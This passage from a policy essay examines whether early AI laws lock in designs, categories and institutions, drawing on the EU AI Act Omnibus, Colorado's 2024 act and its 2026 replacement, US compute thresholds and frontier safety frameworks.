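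The Omnibus also changed some of the duties themselves. Companies must now take measures to help their staff learn about AI, but no longer have to ensure that staff know enough about it. Regulation of AI in machinery moved largely to the separate law on machines, and the Commission has to add equivalent safety requirements to that law. The definition of a safety component became narrower, so fewer products will count as high-risk.

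Other changes made the law stricter. From 2 December 2026, the act bans AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers a system whose provider did not intend this use but failed to take reasonable precautions against it. The AI Office, which the Commission set up to supervise general-purpose models, gained sole responsibility for most systems that a company builds on its own model. It can inspect and fine companies.

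A provider can decide that its system poses no significant risk even though it has a listed sensitive use, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. One of the Commission's deregulation proposals would have freed providers from registering such systems in a public database. Cooley reports that the Parliament and the Council rejected this and only simplified the form.

Schiff (2026), in *Future Trends in Global AI Governance*, expected major rules to become harder to update once the AI Act was law. A draft is probably easier to change, but the EU still amended the act within two years of its entry into force, and eight months after first proposing the amendment. The approaching deadline helped, because without an amendment companies would have had to follow rules that nobody had finished preparing for. Changing the act's basic categories would have been a harder test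 of whether it could be updated.

### Colorado's act, from passage to repeal

In May 2024, Colorado passed the first comprehensive state AI law in the United States. It aimed to prevent algorithmic discrimination, in which AI treats people worse because of characteristics such as race or age. The governor, Jared Polis, signed it but asked legislators to make it less burdensome before it was due to take effect on 1 February 2026.

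They could not agree how. In August 2025, a special session postponed the start to 30 June 2026 (Colorado Legislative Council Staff, *SB 25B-004*, 2025). One reason was the cost to the state itself. Public agencies also use AI to make decisions, so the government that was supposed to enforce the law also had a financial interest in weakening it. According to Taft's *Colorado Gives Businesses Breathing Room Before AI Act Takes Effect*, the state's budget director put the state's cost at $2.5–5 million a year, and Polis put it at up to $6 million.

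Elon Musk's company xAI then challenged the act in federal court. The attorney general agreed to suspend enforcement during the early stages of the case, and the court made the agreement binding, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Legislators introduced a weaker replacement on 1 May 2026, and Polis signed it on 14 May. It had much broader support than the 2024 act, with final votes of 57 to 6 in the House and 34 to 1 in the Senate, compared with 41 to 22 and 28 to 7.

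The table compares the official summary in the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) with the text of its new act, *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026).

| Duty or right | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing discrimination | Reasonable care by developers and users | No separate duty; existing discrimination law applies |
| Risk management programme and impact assessment | Expected of companies using high-risk AI | Dropped |
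| Yearly check for discrimination | Expected | Dropped |
| Reporting discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days | Dropped |
| Documents from developer to user | Expected | Required, in a simpler form |
| Notice that a computer influences the decision | Yes | Yes, with an explanation within 30 days of a bad outcome |
| Correction of wrong personal data | Yes | Yes |
| Human review of a bad outcome | If technically feasible | If commercially reasonable |

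The new act mostly removed duties to look for problems in advance and kept the rights of people who have already had a bad outcome. This shifts much of the work of finding problems to the individual. A rejected job applicant can find an error in their own data, but they can't see that a program rejects older applicants more often, which an impact assessment might have revealed.

The new act has stricter rules for human review. The person who reviews a decision must have the authority to change it and the training to review it, must look at the available primary evidence, and may not simply adopt the computer's output. But the act exempts many tools for preventing fraud, so it could leave out programs like SyRI.

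The act also regulates "automated decision-making technology" instead of "high-risk artificial intelligence". The new term covers many rule-based programs as well as learned ones. The act kept the idea of a "consequential decision", which is one about important matters such as work, housing, credit or public benefits, but removed legal services from the list.

California uses a category similar to Colorado's. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares the two states' rules, which take effect on 1 January 2027 and cover lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare. California requires more detailed notice beforehand but mainly regulates decisions made without real human involvement, while Colorado also covers tools that only influence an official or manager.

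Companies are still seeking more time. The US Chamber of Commerce wants another twelve months after the attorney general publishes the final rules. It objects in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) that a promise to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" does not bind the attorney general. Colorado has now set three starting dates for its AI rules, and none of the main duties has yet applied.

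The original act has been repealed, but a July 2026 federal proposal against state AI laws still cited its ban on algorithmic discrimination, according to *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026).

### What survived the 2023 executive order

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 directed federal agencies to write standards and rules for AI, and required developers of the largest models to report their training plans and safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. An executive order is the easiest kind of early rule to reverse, because the next president can revoke it without a vote in Congress.

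The reporting duty disappeared, but some of what agencies had done under the order remained. The Department of Commerce had set up an AI Safety Institute to test advanced models. In June 2025, the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and put more emphasis on competition and national security in its mission. It continued to test models and work with their developers. It probably survived because its technical expertise was also useful to a president who rejected the policy behind it.

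The rules for the government's own use of AI partly survived. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) traces them through several administrations. Agencies have had to keep inventories of their AI systems since December 2020. A 2024 memorandum also required them to tell people about AI, let them opt out, and provide human review and appeals. Its replacement in April 2025 kept the inventories, appeals and human oversight, but no longer required agencies to notify people or let them opt out.

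The inventories are weak evidence that the 2023 order had lasting effects, because they began during Trump's first term. The right to appeal is better evidence, but people who don't know that AI was involved have little reason to appeal on that ground.

Gaikwad and colleagues found a similar imbalance in North Carolina, where they interviewed nine members of the state's AI council and analysed 49 documents from 19 states. State agencies have to record the AI systems they run, but most of the ways for people to challenge those systems are still only recommendations. The researchers warn that inventories and published plans could build public trust before people have rights they can enforce, which they call "legitimacy before protection". They present this as a risk to test and have not measured whether it happens.

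### How 10^26 outlived the order

The executive order applied its reporting duty to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, each a simple calculation such as adding or multiplying two numbers. No known model had used that many when Biden signed the order. About six weeks later, EU negotiators settled on a threshold of 10^25, a tenth as many.

The training-compute thresholds in EU and Californian law have different legal effects. In the EU, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations counts as having systemic risk unless its developer can show otherwise, and developers of models with systemic risk have to assess and reduce severe risks. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. In California, 10^26 operations is part of the definition of a frontier model, so a model trained with less compute is outside the law however capable it is.

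California's legislature combined 10^26 with a cost limit in SB 1047, which was vetoed. In 2025 it kept 10^26 but dropped the cost limit in SB 53, which became law. New York used the same number in its RAISE Act. The threshold is therefore still in use, although the order that introduced it was revoked and the first state bill to use it was vetoed.

The thresholds can miss capable models, as two examples show. Training is commonly estimated to take six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That works out to 3.8 × 10^25 operations, above the EU's threshold but below California's. The model behind DeepSeek's R1 uses 37 billion parameters at a time and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which works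 out to 3.3 × 10^24 operations. That is only a third of the EU's threshold, although R1 was one of the best reasoning models of its time.

In *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) argue that regulators like computation and model size because they are easy to define and measure, but that both are often poor proxies for the harm a model can do. They recommend regulating uses and consequences instead, and giving technical measures a limited role. A defender of the threshold could reply that it only decides which developers must test and report, and that a crude rule is better than testing every model to make that decision.

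Legislators keep choosing computation because it is easy to measure, but that does not explain why four American texts (the executive order, SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act) contain exactly the same number. Legislators probably copied it. A legislator who uses an existing figure has less to justify, and companies that operate in several states prefer a common definition. These are coordination benefits of the kind Arthur and Pierson describe, but they fall well short of lock-in because nobody would have to rebuild anything if the number changed.

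Keeping the same number may also hide changes in the law. California counts the computation used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which developers now use much more than in 2023. The threshold will cover more models as training runs grow. If the largest runs grow fourfold a year, a company that has just reached the EU's threshold will reach California's about 20 months later.

The Commission can change the EU's threshold without new legislation. This power lasts five years from August 2024 and then renews automatically unless the Parliament or the Council objects. California's technology department must recommend updates to the definitions every year from 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them. The EU threshold should therefore be easier to correct, though the Commission has not yet changed it.

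### Frontier safety frameworks become law

Frontier safety frameworks began as voluntary company policies. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, followed by OpenAI in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. In these frameworks, a developer typically names dangerous abilities, such as giving substantial help to someone making a biological weapon, and describes how it will test for them and what safeguards it will add if a model comes close to having them. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised governments that they would publish such policies.

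SB 53 turned this practice into a legal duty from January 2026. It requires developers with annual revenue over $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 operations to publish a framework and follow it. The framework must explain, among other things, how the developer recognises catastrophic risks and protects its models from theft, but the developer chooses its own danger levels and most of its safeguards. California can impose penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

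In a hypothetical case, one company promises that outside experts will test every new model, while another promises only to test its models itself. If both release a model after only internal tests, the first has broken the law because it broke its promise, but the second has not. Companies therefore take on more legal risk by making careful promises than by making vague ones.

SB 53 also lets companies change their frameworks if they publish the new version and their reasons. In February 2026, a month after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause training if it could not guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. The main reason it gave was that competitors had not made the same commitment. The law did not stop this change, though it would have stopped Anthropic from abandoning its framework altogether, so it protects the existence of the policies better than their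 content.

The European Commission published its code of practice for general-purpose models in July 2025. Developers of models with systemic risk who sign it must write a framework, submit it to the AI Office, and report on each model. They have less freedom under the code than under SB 53. They must all consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. In many cases they also need outside evaluators. But they still set their own level of acceptable risk.

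Signing the code is voluntary, but the AI Act duties it helps companies meet are binding. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The original act let the Commission make a code generally valid throughout the EU. The Omnibus removed this power, noting that codes have limited legal effect and that following one does not create a legal presumption of compliance. The AI Office can still enforce the act's duties, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models.

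The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Before signing it in December, Governor Kathy Hochul agreed changes with legislators that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's. New York still kept some stricter rules. Developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California, and a new state office will oversee developers. AI Law Tracker gives the Act's starting date as 1 January 2027.

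These laws therefore adopted the companies' kind of document as the legal standard and left most decisions about its content to the companies. They also gave regulators rules they could tighten, as New York did with the reporting deadline. So far the tightening has mainly affected what companies must report and who checks it. No law has yet set a level of risk above which a developer must stop.

The Finnish law also kept an existing practice and added requirements to document it and name who is responsible, but it set a limit by excluding cases that need individual judgment. The ban in New York's original bill would have set a similar limit for frontier models. Legislators gave up the ban, which suggests that writing company practice into law can make a stricter alternative harder to pass, because opponents can point to an existing rule that costs companies less. But the tech industry and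 the federal government also opposed strict state laws, and Hochul might have weakened the bill even without California's example.

### Scoring designs, categories and institutions

The table gives a rough score for each object that an early rule might lock in. "Weak" means a plausible pressure without clear evidence of an effect, "moderate" means that the object survived a serious attempt to revise it, and "strong" means that it also spread to other laws.

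| Case | Technical design | Legal category | Institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Weak: a reason to keep exempt designs unchanged | Moderate: the main risk categories remain | Moderate: the AI Office gained powers |
| Colorado's 2024 act | None: it never applied | Moderate: "consequential decision" remains, "high-risk AI" does not | None: it created no new agency |
| 2023 executive order | None found | Strong: other laws adopted its threshold | Moderate: the testing institute survived under a new name |
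| Compute thresholds | Weak: a reason to train below the limit | Strong: 10^26 spread to two states | None of their own |
| Frontier safety frameworks | None found: developers can still change their models | Strong: a voluntary document became a legal duty | Weak: new oversight has barely begun |

No case scores above "weak" for lock-in of technical design, the kind people usually mean when they cite typewriters and railway gauges. This may be because these laws mostly regulate how companies assess and report on their systems, and rarely specify what engineers must build.

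Legislators can still abandon a category that has a "strong" score. Colorado dropped the term "high-risk artificial intelligence" after two years, although the EU also used it. Categories can also last because they are sensible. Decisions about jobs, homes and benefits matter a great deal to people whatever technology is used to make them, so legislators might have chosen this category even if they had started from nothing.

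### Does quick revision refute lock-in?

The original duties in these laws have largely proved reversible. Dickinson's worry that hasty rules are hard to remove does not fit Colorado, where legislators replaced an unpopular act within two weeks of agreeing on a text. Nor does it fit the EU, which usually takes years to legislate.

The opposing argument is that the revisions kept the structure the first laws had created. The EU moved dates and adjusted duties but kept its risk categories, and Colorado kept regulating consequential decisions. Nobody returned to having no law on the subject. This is good evidence for path dependence, because the first text determined what later legislators argued about, but poor evidence for lock-in, which would require someone to have seriously tried to leave the structure and found it too difficult.

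Most of the revisions also loosened duties, though the new European bans and New York's reporting deadline are exceptions. Colorado removed most of its preventive duties, and the EU postponed its most costly ones. The organisations that use or sell the technology gained freedom, as they did from the laws that let public authorities automate, perhaps again because they are better organised than the people affected.

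If so, the technology may be becoming more firmly entrenched than the law. A company that has bought recruitment software and dismissed part of its personnel department has more to lose from a strict rule in 2027 than it had in 2024. Each postponement gives more companies time to reach that position, and the EU's delay also increases the number of their systems that Article 111 exempts. One postponement would then make another more likely, even if the law's text did not change.

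The revisions are an unusually easy test of reversibility because legislators mostly weakened duties that had not yet applied, before companies had spent much on compliance or auditors had built a business around it. The EU's first bans and its rules for general-purpose models were already in force, and the Omnibus left both in place. This fits the theory that rules become harder to remove once people have adapted to them. But the duty on staff knowledge was also in force, and the EU weakened it anyway. The bans and the general-purpose model rules may also have survived because they were cheaper to comply with, or because they did not depend on unfinished standards.

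These revisions were not independent. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) links the repeal to Trump's efforts to override state laws and to the EU's agreement to delay its own act. A single change in political mood could explain much of what happened in all three places, so together they provide less evidence about reversibility than three independent cases would. A mood that favoured regulation might have led to equally quick revisions towards stricter rules.

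Two or three years is also a very short time in which to test a theory about long-term effects. Leaded petrol stayed on sale for more than 70 years, but a study of its first three would have found little that was hard to reverse. Better tests begin when the duties apply, in January 2027 in Colorado and New York and in December 2027 for sensitive uses in Europe. The August 2030 deadline for European public authorities will be especially informative, because some offices will by then have relied on a learned system for many years. If they aren't ready, the EU will have to choose between switching those systems off and giving the offices more time.
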